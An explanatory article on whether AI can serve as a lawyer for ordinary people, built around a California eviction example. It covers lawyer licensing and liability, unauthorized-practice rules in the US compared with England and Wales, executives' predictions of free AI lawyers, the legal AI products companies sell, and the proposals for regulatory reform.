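# The promise of an AI lawyer for everyone, and what licensing and liability law allow

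## What a lawyer provides besides answers

"AI lawyer" is a loose name for software that helps people with legal problems in place of a human lawyer. Most of it now runs on large language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text to answer questions in fluent prose. General chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude will discuss a lease or a divorce, and some companies sell software made only for legal problems. For about a decade, technology executives have promised that such software will give ordinary people their own lawyer, free or nearly free.

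Whether it can do so depends partly on how good the answers are. But a lawyer in the United States or in England and Wales also holds a licence, which carries duties to the client and consequences for breaching them. In the US, each state licenses its own lawyers, generally under the authority of its highest court. England and Wales, which share a legal system, have solicitors, who mostly advise and prepare cases, barristers, who mostly argue them in court, and some smaller legal professions.

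### Four kinds of help

Suppose a tenant in California is behind on the rent, and on a Friday her landlord hands her a three-day notice to pay or move out. She has until the following Wednesday, as the law firm Hanson Bridgett explained in *New Timing Requirements for Certain California Eviction Actions Take Effect September 1* (2019), because California no longer counts weekends or court holidays for notices of this kind. Before September 2019, her deadline would have been Monday. If that Monday is Labor Day, she now has until Thursday, an example given in the California Department of Real Estate's *2026 Landlord Tenant Guide* (2026).

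All of this is legal information, because it states the law in general and applies to any tenant with the same kind of notice. Anyone may give it, according to the Indiana Supreme Court's *Legal Information vs. Legal Advice*, a set of guidelines for librarians, social workers and others who help the public with the courts.

Giving legal advice means applying the law to one person's facts and telling them what to do, and the tenant's facts could change the answer. If the landlord taped the notice to her door on Friday but did not mail the required copy until Monday, the notice period starts on Tuesday and ends on Thursday. If the landlord accuses her of a violation that the law does not let a tenant correct, weekends count and the period ends on Monday. A notice has no legal effect if it demands more rent than she owes or adds a late fee to the rent.

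A lawyer who spotted a $50 late fee in the notice would still have to decide what to tell her. She could pay the rent she actually owes by Wednesday and keep her tenancy. Or she could stay, wait for the landlord to sue and argue that the fee makes the notice defective. If she lost, she would lose the home, and the judgment would stay on her credit report for seven years. The better choice depends on how much money she has, how badly she wants to stay and how sure the lawyer is about the fee. *Legal advice vs. legal information*, a guide from the National Center for State Courts, calls advice "strategy", which seems about right.

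The Indiana guidelines include a question very like hers, in which a tenant asks whether his landlord can legally make him leave tomorrow. In the model reply, the librarian or social worker explains that removing someone generally takes a formal court process and points him to a court manual and legal aid, without answering yes or no.

Drafting comes next if the tenant stays and the landlord sues. In California she usually has ten court days to file a written answer, on a form with boxes for the possible defences and space for the facts behind them. She may lose any defence she leaves out. If she files nothing, the court can enter a default judgment, and she loses the case and her home without a trial. She must also get a copy to the landlord, but another adult has to mail it and sign a form to prove it. Someone who drafts for her chooses which boxes to tick and writes up the facts so that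 they support those defences. Indiana's librarians and social workers may tell a person that she has left a space blank, but not whether the form is right or what words to put in it.

Representing a tenant means presenting her evidence in court, questioning the landlord, and often settling the case in the corridor beforehand. She needs this help quickly, because a California eviction trial normally takes place within 20 days of either side's request for a date.

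An English tenant would need the same kinds of help on a different timetable. According to the UK government's guide *Notices of possession served from 1 May 2026*, a private landlord must give a reason for wanting the property back and cannot take it without a court order. Once the landlord goes to court, the tenant has 14 days to return a defence form. She can get free legal advice from a government scheme as soon as the notice arrives, and may be able to get a free representative on the day of the hearing. If the landlord proves the case, some grounds require the judge to order her out, but others allow the judge to refuse, and a person who presents her circumstances well could then make a good deal of difference.

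### What comes with the licence

A knowledgeable friend could do much of this for the tenant, and perhaps do it well. A licensed lawyer first gives her some assurance that the lawyer has passed a test. *Understanding Unauthorized Practice of Law ("UPL") Issues* (2026), from Colorado's Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel, explains that a licence there requires a degree from an accredited law school, a pass in the bar examination and a finding of good character and fitness. The official comment on Texas's equivalent rule, reproduced in the University of Houston Law Center's *V. Law Firms and Associations*, gives as a reason for such tests that people who need a lawyer's judgment generally cannot tell whether they are getting adequate service. If somebody wrongly assures the tenant that the late fee makes no difference, she will probably find out only after the deadline.

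The lawyer also owes the tenant duties. Colorado's regulator lists loyalty, competence, diligence and candour. In England and Wales, the professional principles in the *Legal Services Act 2007* require lawyers to keep clients' affairs confidential and, as a duty to the court, to act with independence in the interests of justice. So the lawyer may not secretly work for the landlord too, and may not tell the judge that the tenant paid in March when both lawyer and tenant know she did not.

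Lawyers must keep their clients' information confidential, and two rules of evidence limit what others can force lawyer or client to disclose. Attorney-client privilege prevents the other side from demanding as evidence confidential communications between client and lawyer made for the purpose of legal advice. If the tenant tells her lawyer that she spent the rent on a car repair, the landlord cannot make either of them repeat the conversation in court. Work-product protection, a US rule, shields material prepared for litigation, such as notes on the weak points of her case, from the other side. English law has its own, similar forms of privilege. It is disputed whether any such protection covers a conversation with a chatbot.

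A regulator can suspend a lawyer who breaks the rules, or disbar them, which ends their licence. In Colorado, a disbarred lawyer who keeps practising risks fines and prison for contempt. Such discipline probably helps future clients more than a tenant who has already lost her home and wants compensation. To get it, she has to sue for legal malpractice, which is a lawyer's failure to meet the professional standard of care. If her lawyer forgot the ten-day deadline and she lost by default, she would have a claim, though she would normally have to show that her defence had merit.

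The value of that claim depends on whether the lawyer can pay. In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) requires the firms it authorises to carry insurance of at least £2 million per claim, or £3 million for certain types of firm. A firm may not set a lower limit on its liability in its contract with a client. The insurer cannot refuse to pay on the ground that the firm misled it when buying the policy, and if the firm closes, cover must generally continue for another six years. These insurance rules do not apply to solicitors who practise outside an authorised firm.

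Clients of SRA-authorised firms can count on their lawyer being insured, but clients in most of the US cannot. Oregon and Idaho are the only states that require lawyers to carry malpractice insurance, according to the Oregon State Bar Professional Liability Fund's *Who We Are*. *The Politics of Lawyer Regulation* reports that in some states more than 40% of lawyers who practise alone have no insurance, and their victims often cannot find anyone to bring a malpractice case. Many of these clients can afford to sue only if the new lawyer works for a share of the winnings, and a lawyer has little reason to do that when an uninsured defendant may be unable to pay.

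### Who may do a lawyer's work

The unauthorized practice of law (UPL) is doing legal work for others, without a licence, that a US state reserves to lawyers. In Colorado, for example, a person without a licence generally cannot advise someone else on the law, interpret how it applies to their situation, choose or draft legal documents for them, represent them in a legal matter or prepare their case for trial. A court can order an offender to stop and may also punish them. In Indiana, it is a misdemeanour to conduct a trial or carry on a lawyer's business without being admitted to the bar.

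The limits of law practice are much less clear. According to the Texas comment, definitions of it are too often "so broad as to be meaningless" and amount to saying that law practice is whatever lawyers do. States also differ on ordinary acts. Indiana lets a librarian help someone pick a form from an approved online library, while Colorado treats picking a form for another person as legal practice.

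Colorado also has exceptions, some with odd results. The state's supreme court allows a licensed real estate broker handling a lease to fill in a demand for rent on an approved form for a customer, but the tenant's neighbour has no similar permission to fill in the tenant's reply. Some states have begun to license people with narrower training than lawyers. Colorado does so for family law. Oregon does so for family and landlord-tenant law, so a tenant there with a Friday notice could hire a licensed paralegal, who must carry the same malpractice cover as a lawyer.

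People may still represent themselves in court without a lawyer. This is not UPL, although the permission does not extend to a spouse or a parent. Self-representation is also extremely common. Colorado judges Maria Berkenkotter and Lino Lipinsky de Orlov reported in *Can Robot Lawyers Close the Access to Justice Gap?* (*Colorado Lawyer*, 2024) that roughly 98% of defendants in the state's county court civil cases had no lawyer in the previous year, mostly because they could not afford one or find one to act for free. A tenant who asks a chatbot for help and then files her own answer is therefore not committing UPL. Regulators and courts have yet to settle whether the company that supplies the chatbot is.

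England and Wales starts from the other end. Section 12 of the Act sets out six reserved legal activities, which only authorised or exempt persons may carry on: speaking for someone in court; conducting litigation; preparing certain documents to do with property or court proceedings; preparing probate papers, which deal with a dead person's estate; the work of notaries; and administering oaths. Carrying on a reserved activity without authorisation or an exemption is a crime. Everything else is open to anybody, and the Legal Services Board, the body that oversees the legal regulators, confirms in *Reserved legal activities* that this includes legal advice. Even writing a will is off the list. For the tenant, the difference between the two approaches looks roughly like this:

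| Help for the tenant | Colorado | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining how evictions work | Anyone | Anyone |
| Advising her on her own notice | Lawyers, with narrow exceptions | Anyone |
| Drafting her court papers | Lawyers, with narrow exceptions | Authorised or exempt persons |
| Speaking for her at the hearing | Lawyers, with narrow exceptions | Authorised persons, or someone the court permits |

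The English approach allows people without a licence to give cheap legal advice, but their clients lack most of the protections that a licence brings. If the tenant takes her notice to an SRA-authorised firm, her solicitor must follow the SRA's rules and the firm must carry insurance. An unlicensed adviser may charge for the same advice without having to meet either requirement.

### Three meanings of "AI lawyer"

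People who argue about AI lawyers often mean different things by the term. Some mean an AI that answers legal questions. It can tell the tenant that a Friday notice runs until Wednesday and, if she types in the details, that the late fee may have invalidated the notice. General chatbots answer such questions every day, sometimes well and sometimes badly.

Others mean an AI that does a lawyer's tasks. It would read her notice, work out the deadline, choose the defences, write the answer and prepare her for the hearing. These tasks are not sharply separate from answering questions. In 2024 the two Colorado judges noted that ChatGPT could already tell a divorcing spouse which of the state's more than 100 family law forms to complete, and how. A human who does that for someone else in Colorado must be licensed.

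An AI in a lawyer's legal position would owe the tenant loyalty, and what she told it would be privileged. A judge would have to let it speak for her. If it missed the ten-day deadline, a regulator could take away its licence, and she could recover her losses from it or its insurer. No AI has that position in the US or in England and Wales. The *Colorado Lawyer* article states that "machines cannot become members of the bar." A law firm can hand much of its work to AI, but the firm and its lawyers then hold the licences and are responsible for the result. Better software will give better answers and handle more tasks, but a lawyer's legal position has to come from a change in the law or from a licensed person or firm that agrees to take responsibility for the AI.

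## What executives and companies have promised

The clearest promises of a free AI lawyer come from Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist who co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems. He has a lot of money invested in AI. His firm, Khosla Ventures, bought 5% of OpenAI for $50 million in 2019, according to Entrepreneur India's *Vinod Khosla's AI Vision* (2025). Other executives have made similar promises, but several of those are for something less than a lawyer.

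### Khosla's free lawyers

By 2023, Joshua Browder's company DoNotPay was already selling a "robot lawyer". That year, Khosla told Eric Newcomer's *Cerebral Valley* podcast that within ten years, so by 2033, everybody would have free doctors and tutors, and "free lawyers so they can access the legal system." The remark appears in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Investor Predicts There Will Be A Billion Bipedal Robots*. A chatbot that only answers questions gives a tenant little access to the legal system, so Khosla, taken at his word, was promising at least an AI that does a lawyer's tasks, and perhaps one that a judge would allow to speak in court.

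A year later, at a Forbes conference in New York, he gave a longer timeline. He predicted that "almost all the expertise will be free", and mentioned structural engineers and oncologists but not lawyers. Quartz reported that he expected the technology to make this possible within a decade but thought full adoption could take 20 to 25 years. A tenant who could expect a free lawyer in 2033 under his first promise might have to wait until between 2044 and 2049 under this schedule, even if the technology was ready by 2034.

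Khosla did mention lawyers in *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?*, an essay from the same year. "We could have lawyers for every citizen 24x7," he wrote, adding that they would "amplify our professionals 10-fold". That sounds like human lawyers using AI to serve many more clients, which is much less radical than replacing lawyers with AI. He also expected legal advice to become a nearly free government service, like roads or national defence, so taxpayers would presumably cover the cost. He set no date for any of this, and he conceded that AI's ability to do a job "does not mean all societies will allow it".

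By May 2025, Khosla's promise no longer included human professionals. The slides for a talk, also called *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?* (Khosla, 2025), list "Free lawyers for every citizen" and AI agents that "provide free legal services". That August, on the Indian podcast *People by WTF*, he asked listeners to imagine every Indian with a personal tutor, lawyer and doctor "better than what a billionaire could afford today", for under a dollar a month. He called this "a no-brainer". Again he gave no date, but he suggested that the Indian government provide AI services as common infrastructure, as it had done with UPI, the country's digital payment system.

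Khosla has changed his dates for the technology considerably. In March 2023 he said that AI could do 80% of jobs in 25 years, or by 2048. Three years later he told Fortune that this would begin in about 2030 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla believes AI will be able to do 80%*). His figures are also somewhat inconsistent. In the same statement he described 80% of jobs as "two-thirds of all jobs", while his essay estimated about 80% of the work in 80% of jobs, which comes to 64%. When Fortune asked him to picture life in 2040, he said, "Almost all expertise globally will be free."

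Khosla is less sure about governments. In July 2026 Elon Musk predicted that money would not matter in 2036, and Khosla replied that this would happen "only if the politics permits this great abundance", as Fortune (2026) reported. The condition is sensible, given the US rules on unauthorized practice, but it makes his promise harder to test. If nobody has a free lawyer in 2033, he can say that the technology was ready and blame the politicians.

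### Suleyman on tasks, Hoffman on assistants

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI would reach human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks. He gave lawyers as his first example of white-collar work "where you're sitting down at a computer", and said that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" in 12 to 18 months, which means between February and August 2027. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*, which carries the full quotation, also notes that Microsoft has an interest in the matter because it has invested billions in OpenAI and Anthropic and sells its own AI assistant, Copilot.

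Suleyman's claim covers only the tasks a lawyer does at a computer. For the tenant, these would include drafting the answer but not questioning the landlord in front of a judge. Suleyman also made no promise about who would benefit. A law firm that automates most of its drafting may lower its prices, take on poorer clients, or simply make more money.

News reports lost much of this. Angelo (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, quoted Suleyman accurately on "most" tasks, but the Fortune headline referred to "all white-collar work". TechRadar, which traced the quotation to the Financial Times's video interview on YouTube, reported that AI would be able to replace white-collar "job roles". TechFinitive's *Microsoft's head of AI says office workers will be obsolete by 2026* was the furthest from the original, because Suleyman had spoken of workers' tasks and the earliest date he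 gave falls in 2027.

Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a Silicon Valley investor, predicted on the podcast *Money and Wealth with John Hope Bryant* in 2026 that everyone would have a medical assistant that costs essentially nothing to run "within a small number of years". He expected the same of legal and educational assistants, with "substantial quality for free for everyone in society". South reported these predictions in *LinkedIn Co-Founder*, under a headline that included the phrase "Free Lawyers, Doctors and Teachers".

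Hoffman's example shows that his claim is modest. He suggested that people paste a document such as a rental agreement into ChatGPT or Claude and ask, "Is there anything I should be worried about here?" People can already use AI to answer legal questions this way. The part of his prediction that remains open is how good the free version will be, and "a small number of years" is too vague to set a deadline.

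His host was thinking of something closer to a lawyer. Bryant had once spent six figures on legal fees in a case that seemed obvious to him, and he thought AI could bring the cost of similar help down to "5 figures and maybe 4." That would make a big difference to a small business, but a tenant who is behind on the rent cannot afford even four figures.

Other executives have made broader predictions that would also cover lawyers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned in May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. In January 2026 Musk said that AI could match or exceed human intelligence as early as that year. Neither man promised an AI lawyer, though AI that capable could presumably draft an answer to an eviction claim.

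OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged on a podcast in July 2025 that people confide in ChatGPT as if it were a therapist or a life coach, but their conversations lack the legal confidentiality they would have with a lawyer. Artificial Lawyer's *ChatGPT Has No Legal Privilege* (2025) quotes him as saying, "We haven't figured that out yet."

The table below lists the main promises in date order. The last column shows which of the three meanings of "AI lawyer" each one seems to involve.

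| Speaker and date | Promise | Due | Kind of "AI lawyer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khosla, 2023 | Free lawyers for everybody | 2033 | Tasks at least, perhaps legal position |
| Khosla, 2024 (conference) | Almost all expertise free | Possible by 2034, full adoption 2044 to 2049 | Answers and tasks, with no mention of lawyers |
| Khosla, 2024 (essay) | Lawyers for every citizen at all hours | No date | Tasks, alongside human professionals |
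| Khosla, August 2025 | A personal lawyer for every Indian for under a dollar a month | No date | Tasks at least, perhaps legal position |
| Suleyman, February 2026 | AI does most of a lawyer's computer tasks | February to August 2027 | Tasks |
| Hoffman, 2026 | Free legal assistants for everyone | "A small number of years" | Answers |

Only Khosla himself used the word "lawyer" for what people would get; in his case it did not come from a headline writer. But none of the promises in the table covers who would hold the licence or who would compensate a client for a missed deadline.

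### The optimists' argument

Optimists start from the fact that most people with a legal problem have no lawyer for AI to replace. *Legal AI-d to Your Service* (Holt, 2023) cites a 2015 national study in which at least one side had no lawyer in 76% of civil cases. Anthropic puts the share of civil litigants without a lawyer at roughly 80%. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because the 76% includes cases in which only one side had no lawyer, but both describe a very large number of people.

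For these people, the fair comparison is between an AI and no help at all. An AI that gets some answers wrong may be worse than a good housing lawyer but still much better than a tenant guessing on her own. Khosla makes this argument mostly about medicine. His essay argues that there is no realistic way to train enough human doctors for every child in poor countries, and that critics of AI therapy should ask people who cannot get treatment whether they would welcome AI therapy. The argument applies fairly well to law, though it assumes that a wrong answer does no more harm than no answer. For example, a tenant who wrongly believes her notice is invalid may stay and fight a case she would otherwise have settled.

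Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, made a broader case in an interview published by Microsoft. She argues that people with easy, reliable access to legal help can stand up to an employer, for example, which gives them economic security and some protection from oppression. At the time, companies such as Harvey and Casetext were building legal tools with OpenAI, but only lawyers and their corporate clients could use them. Hadfield thought the tools could reach everyone if their makers adapted them to ordinary people's problems and regulators created a suitable licence for them. She had helped Utah's supreme court design a scheme for this in 2019. Her optimism therefore depends on changing the rules, whereas Khosla tends to treat the rules as an obstacle that will be removed once AI has proved better than people.

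The argument also rests on cost. A human lawyer can sell each hour only once, so advising a million tenants takes roughly a million times as much work as advising one. Once a company has trained an AI model, advising another tenant costs it little more than the computing. "If you can generate a billion doctors overnight, each becomes nearly free," Khosla said on the Indian podcast, and he compares this with the way microprocessors made computing power almost free. South describes queries that cost pennies. At that price, a hundred questions about an eviction would cost a few dollars.

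This seems right about the advice, but less so about the other things a licensed lawyer provides. Somebody still has to insure the advice and, if the tenant wants representation, go to the hearing. Cheaper computing does not by itself reduce those costs.

Software also works at night and on weekends. The tenant with the Friday notice may not reach a lawyer or a legal aid office until Monday, but she can start with a chatbot at once and ask the same question as many times as she needs. Sonja Ebron, whose company Courtroom5 sells help to people without lawyers, says Claude can reach them "in the moment they're scared and searching for answers."

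Optimists expect AI to make fewer mistakes over time, and they have some reason to. In September 2026 OpenAI released Astra for Law, which combines its GPT-6 Astra model with a legal search index and instructions for legal analysis. OpenAI tested it on 200 legal research questions from the testing company Vals AI, and it answered 54% correctly, as Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research*. The same model with ordinary web search answered 38.7% correctly. OpenAI achieved this large improvement without training a new model, and models also keep improving.

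A system that fails 46% of hard research questions still needs a lawyer to check it. But usefulness may not rise in proportion to scores. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (2026), legal AI has limited use on its own below a certain level of dependability and becomes immensely powerful above it. Nobody knows exactly where that level is. If the idea is right, a few more years of steady improvement could take the tenant from an AI whose every answer needs checking to one she can reasonably rely on, and progress would look disappointing until shortly before that change.

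Khosla adds that people will need their own AI because companies will have it. He imagines a personal agent that acts only in its owner's interest and defends the owner against businesses' AI, a contest he compares to "Spy vs. Spy". A landlord with hundreds of flats can already use AI to send notices. On this view, a tenant without AI will be worse off than before, even if the law has not changed.

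### What the companies sell

The AI developers have so far built their legal products mainly for lawyers. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft each launched one between May and October 2026, in that order. All four took much the same approach, according to *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal* (Ambrogi, 2026). Each offers legal skills, connections to the specialist software lawyers already use, and a promise that lawyers will get more done.

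Anthropic's launch post, *Claude per il settore legale* (2026), describes more than 20 connectors, which link Claude to other programs, and 12 plugins, which package common legal tasks. One plugin reviews supplier contracts, another handles merger paperwork, and a third prepares lawyers to question witnesses. Each starts with questions for the user about the team's standards and who has to approve what. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Even as hallucinations show up in legal filings* that large firms such as Freshfields and Quinn Emanuel were already using Claude on live cases.

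On its product page, *Claude for legal teams*, Anthropic assures customers that "A lawyer stays in charge of the work and judgment." That is nearly the opposite of promising a lawyer to people who don't have one. But it makes commercial sense, because law firms can pay, and they employ licensed people who can check the output and take responsibility for it.

Google followed in August with Gemini Enterprise for Legal. *Introducing Gemini Enterprise for Legal* (Kurian, 2026) presented it as part of a set of products for particular industries. OpenAI at first offered Astra for Law only to selected law firms, so a tenant could not have signed up for it. OpenAI named the legal software companies Harvey and Legora as customers for a later version.

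Microsoft's Copilot for Legal, launched on 15 October, fits awkwardly with Suleyman's prediction because Microsoft is selling it to lawyers as a faster way to do their jobs. It drafts and reviews contracts in Word, tracks the deadlines in them and builds chronologies of cases. One of Microsoft's own lawyers said that a review that might have taken him an hour can now often take several minutes. But in six months of early use, lawyers and other testers kept only about seven in ten of the software's suggested edits, so people were still reading the edits and rejecting many of them. When Microsoft introduced the Word tool on which the product builds, it said the software "handles tedious work, so legal professionals can focus on high-impact decisions", as quoted in Artificial Lawyer's *Microsoft Launches Its Own Legal Agent For Word*. Suleyman may still be right about most tasks by August 2027.

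Anthropic's launch did include help for people without lawyers. "Legal services are out of reach for many people and small businesses," the company wrote, and it offered discounts to legal aid clinics and public defenders. Its partners included the Justice Technology Association, which LawSites (2026) describes as a nonprofit trade group for companies that work on access to justice. Claude users can also connect to several free or low-cost tools from outside organisations. The Free Law Project's tool searches millions of court opinions. Courtroom5's tool takes the details of a person's case, calculates deadlines and suggests next steps in all 50 states.

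Courtroom5's tool is probably the closest thing in the four launches to what Khosla promised. It could help the tenant work out when her answer is due and what to do before then, but she would still have to file the answer and go to the hearing herself. Most people in her position are more likely to use an ordinary chatbot, as Hoffman recommends, and its developer disclaims responsibility for the advice.

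## Two replies: keep lawyers answerable, or change the rules

Bar associations, many practising lawyers and some legislators see a chatbot whose developer disclaims responsibility as just what licensing is meant to prevent. They want legal advice to come from a person whom a regulator can disbar and a client can sue. Researchers who study access to justice, and some court bodies, worry more about people who get no advice at all, and want to loosen the rules so that more people and more software can help.

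### The case for a licence

Legal problems are often less simple than they look to the people who have them. In 1994 P. Terry Anderlini, then president of California's state bar, said that people usually arrive with a problem "with one or two cans tied on its tail". *Unauthorized Practice* (Engstrom and Knowlton, 2026) collects this and similar statements from bar leaders, mainly to argue against them, but Anderlini had a point. A tenant might ask only about her $50 late fee. She might not mention that the landlord taped the notice to her door and mailed the copy three days later, because she doesn't know that this changes her deadline, but a good lawyer would ask how and when she got the notice.

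Most clients also cannot judge the advice they get, and some errors cannot be undone. A mistake in a will may be discovered only after the only person who could correct it has died. Defenders of licensing therefore want to check advisers before they advise anyone, instead of relying on compensation afterwards.

They also want someone to be answerable. Thomas Curtin, president of the New Jersey bar, argued in 1995 that only lawyers have the "education, training, experience, accountability and professional discipline" that effective legal services require. Other critics of reform fear a two-tier market, in which people with money keep their lawyers and everyone else gets much worse service. Such objections have stopped reforms. In August 2024 the Texas Supreme Court gave preliminary approval to rules that would have let trained non-lawyers help low-income Texans, but it shelved the plan after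 many commenters objected, one of whom called this "pseudo-representation". In New York, some legislators back a bill that would let people sue over chatbot answers that only a lawyer could lawfully give. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) criticises the bill as far too broad.

Australian lawyers made similar arguments in *‘Autocomplete on steroids’* (Robbie, 2026) in response to Mustafa Suleyman's prediction that AI would automate most of a lawyer's computer tasks by August 2027. James Glissan, a solicitor, said that law takes judgement, ethics and strategy, and that "Courts ultimately require accountability from a person, not an algorithm." He also said that people increasingly use AI to solve their own legal problems and then need a lawyer to untangle the result. That is probably true of the people he sees, but he is unlikely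 to see people who solved their problems with AI, because they didn't need a lawyer.

Ryan Solomons, who handles disputes, said that language models do not think and are "autocomplete on steroids". This is a weak argument, because a tenant needs the right deadline and does not much care how the software found it. Solomons also expects AI to take over routine tasks and leave lawyers with the harder work, so he agrees with much of what Suleyman predicted.

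Glissan's argument about accountability is much stronger, because it does not depend on the software being bad. If an AI gave one wrong answer in ten thousand, the tenant who received it would still want somebody to compensate her. But the argument assumes that a lawyer could pay, and most US states let lawyers practise without insurance.

### The case for changing the rules

Reformers answer that a tenant without a lawyer gets none of this protection. Even fairly inexperienced lawyers charge about $300 an hour, according to Engstrom and Knowlton, so an afternoon's work on an eviction could cost her more than $1,000.

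The best-known figure on unmet need comes from the Legal Services Corporation (LSC), the largest funder of civil legal aid in the US. It found that low-income Americans received no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of the problems that substantially affected them. This was still the LSC's latest survey result when it published *LSC says $2 billion needed* (2026) in April, but the data date from late 2021. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,003 adults with household incomes of up to 125% of the federal poverty level (Legal Services Corporation, 2022).

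The 92% includes problems for which people never sought legal help. According to the Legal Services Corporation's *Seeking and Receiving Legal Help*, people sought legal help for only 25% of their substantial problems and got too little for 66% of those. So about 17 of the 92 percentage points are problems for which people sought help but didn't get enough, and the other 75 or so are problems for which they didn't seek it.

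Cost explains some of this. Of the people who had not sought help for at least one problem, 46% gave cost as a reason. But respondents thought a lawyer could not help with 44% of their problems, and were unsure about another 30%. Even among people with incomes at least four times the poverty level, the equivalent of the 92% figure was 78%. The American Bar Foundation's *State of the Art in Civil Legal Needs Surveys* (2025) also points out that "no legal help" does not always mean no help, because people often turn to professionals and community groups outside the law.

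These qualifications may strengthen the case for AI. A tenant who does not realise her broken heating is a legal problem will not call a lawyer about it, but she might well describe it to a chatbot.

Demand for legal aid shows more directly how many people want help and cannot get it. LSC-funded organisations turn away 49% of eligible applicants, or 1.8 million people a year, according to the LSC's *Budget Request FY 2027*. Only 29% of the people they help get full representation. This could get worse if the LSC ends all its grants to these organisations, as the White House proposed in April 2026.

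Removing restrictions on who may give legal advice does not by itself ensure that people can find an adviser. Anyone may give legal advice in England and Wales, yet a 2023 Legal Services Board survey of 17,688 people found that 32% of those with a legal need had not had it met. This figure is not comparable with the American 92%, because it counts people of all incomes, whereas the LSC figure counts the problems of poor people. The reason people most often gave for having no professional help was that they could not find anyone willing or able to take the problem on.

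Reformers nonetheless think that American UPL rules keep useful help off the market. Mississippi's supreme court once held that "any exercise of intelligent choice" in advising someone on their legal rights is law practice, which would cover almost any useful answer. Upsolve, a nonprofit, wanted to train volunteers to help New Yorkers fill in a check-the-box form for answering debt claims. It won a court order protecting the programme from New York's UPL laws, but an appeals court set the order aside in 2025 and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. If help with a simple form can lead to years of litigation, a company planning an eviction chatbot for all 50 states has reason to hesitate. It is hard to know how many companies have given up, because nobody tracks unbuilt products.

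Lawyers benefit from the rules and did much to write them. The American Bar Association was founded in 1878 but set up a committee on unauthorized practice only in 1932, during the Great Depression, when many lawyers were short of work. One bar leader of the time warned that lawyers might be driven from "the banquet table". In *Protecting the Profession or the Public?*, Rhode and Ricca (2014) surveyed the officials who enforce the rules and found that in 42% of jurisdictions, at least half of the complaints about unauthorized practice came from lawyers. This self-interest is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't prove that a rule is bad, since a tenant could benefit from a rule that lawyers wrote for their own sake.

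### What the court body proposes

The National Center for State Courts' *Modernizing Unauthorized Practice of Law Regulations to Embrace AI-Driven Solutions* (2025) urges state supreme courts and bar associations to act before less specialised bodies do. It offers three options that a state could combine.

One proposal is to exempt legal AI tools from UPL rules if their makers register each year. A registered company would have to tell users that no attorney provides the service, test its accuracy regularly, protect users' data and give people a way to report errors. It could not disclaim liability. The proposal builds on a North Carolina law, passed after a dispute with the document company LegalZoom, that exempts websites that generate legal documents from a customer's answers. Colorado's supreme court had already set up a subcommittee to consider AI-related changes to its own UPL rules.

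This option has a large gap because it excludes general-purpose AI that nobody markets as a legal tool, even if people use it for legal questions. Most tenants would probably use an ordinary chatbot, and neither the accuracy testing nor the ban on disclaimers would protect them. The chatbot's developer would be no surer whether it was breaking the law.

Another option is a regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator lets companies offer services that UPL rules would otherwise forbid, and collects data on any harm. Utah has run one since 2020. The paper describes three problems with this approach: companies hesitate to build something that may become illegal when the trial ends, supervision is expensive, and no participant in Utah had used advanced generative AI. Stanford Law School's *Legal Innovation After Reform* reports that Utah has also cut the number of participating organisations from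 39 to 11 since 2022.

The most radical option is to punish only people who falsely claim to be lawyers and then represent, advise or draft documents for someone. Alaska's rule is already close to this. Under such a rule, an AI that told the tenant it was not a lawyer could read her notice, advise her and write her answer. The paper's proposal is meant to let courts keep control over who speaks in them, but its model wording would not penalise a person who represented her at the hearing without claiming to be a lawyer, so a state would need to fix that. The state would also rely on consumer law, negligence claims and companies' reputations to protect her, and a tenant who has just lost her home is badly placed to sue.

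### Do the rules protect clients?

Officials who enforce the rules against unauthorized practice of law have little evidence of harm. Rhode and Ricca reached representatives of 42 states and the District of Columbia in 2013. Of those who answered, 84% considered unauthorized practice a threat to the public, but 69% could not recall a single serious injury in the past year. Nearly all the injuries the others reported involved immigration fraud, in which someone typically took a large sum from an undocumented immigrant and then did nothing.

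This is weaker evidence against the rules than it first appears. A tenant who loses because of bad advice may never realise that the advice was to blame, and enforcement may have prevented some injuries. An official in Missouri admitted not knowing how often unlicensed help goes wrong or right. The survey also predates chatbots by almost a decade.

Studies of what non-lawyers actually achieve are more useful. Engstrom and Knowlton reviewed nearly a century of them and concluded that specially trained non-lawyers can do high-quality legal work. Two US agencies that allow both kinds of representative have published success rates:

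| Claims or appeals | No representative | Non-lawyer | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security, 1983 | 43.7% | 54.5% | 59% |
| Veterans' benefits, 2024 | 29.7% | 37.5% | 42.7% |

In both, having a non-lawyer was associated with most of the improvement seen with a lawyer. A large study in England and Wales, published in 2003, compared solicitors with non-lawyer advisers on housing, debt, employment and benefits. It used 82,705 closed cases, file reviews by experienced solicitors, and people posing as clients. The non-lawyers got better results and had slightly more satisfied clients.

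None of these studies assigned clients to advisers at random, so the non-lawyers may have had easier cases. They were also human specialists, and the veterans' agents, for instance, had passed an exam. Non-lawyers did worse in Wisconsin tax appeals, where many did not understand the procedure. The evidence still counts heavily against the claim that only a lawyer can give competent help, but it supports new licences for trained people better than letting anyone sell advice.

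A study of unemployment hearings in Washington, DC, points to a different danger. Employers with non-lawyer representatives did worse than those with lawyers, but the gap disappeared when the representative turned up. The firms that employed the non-lawyers were skipping hearings to save money. An AI company with competent software could still fail its users in a similar way, for example by giving free users a cheaper model.

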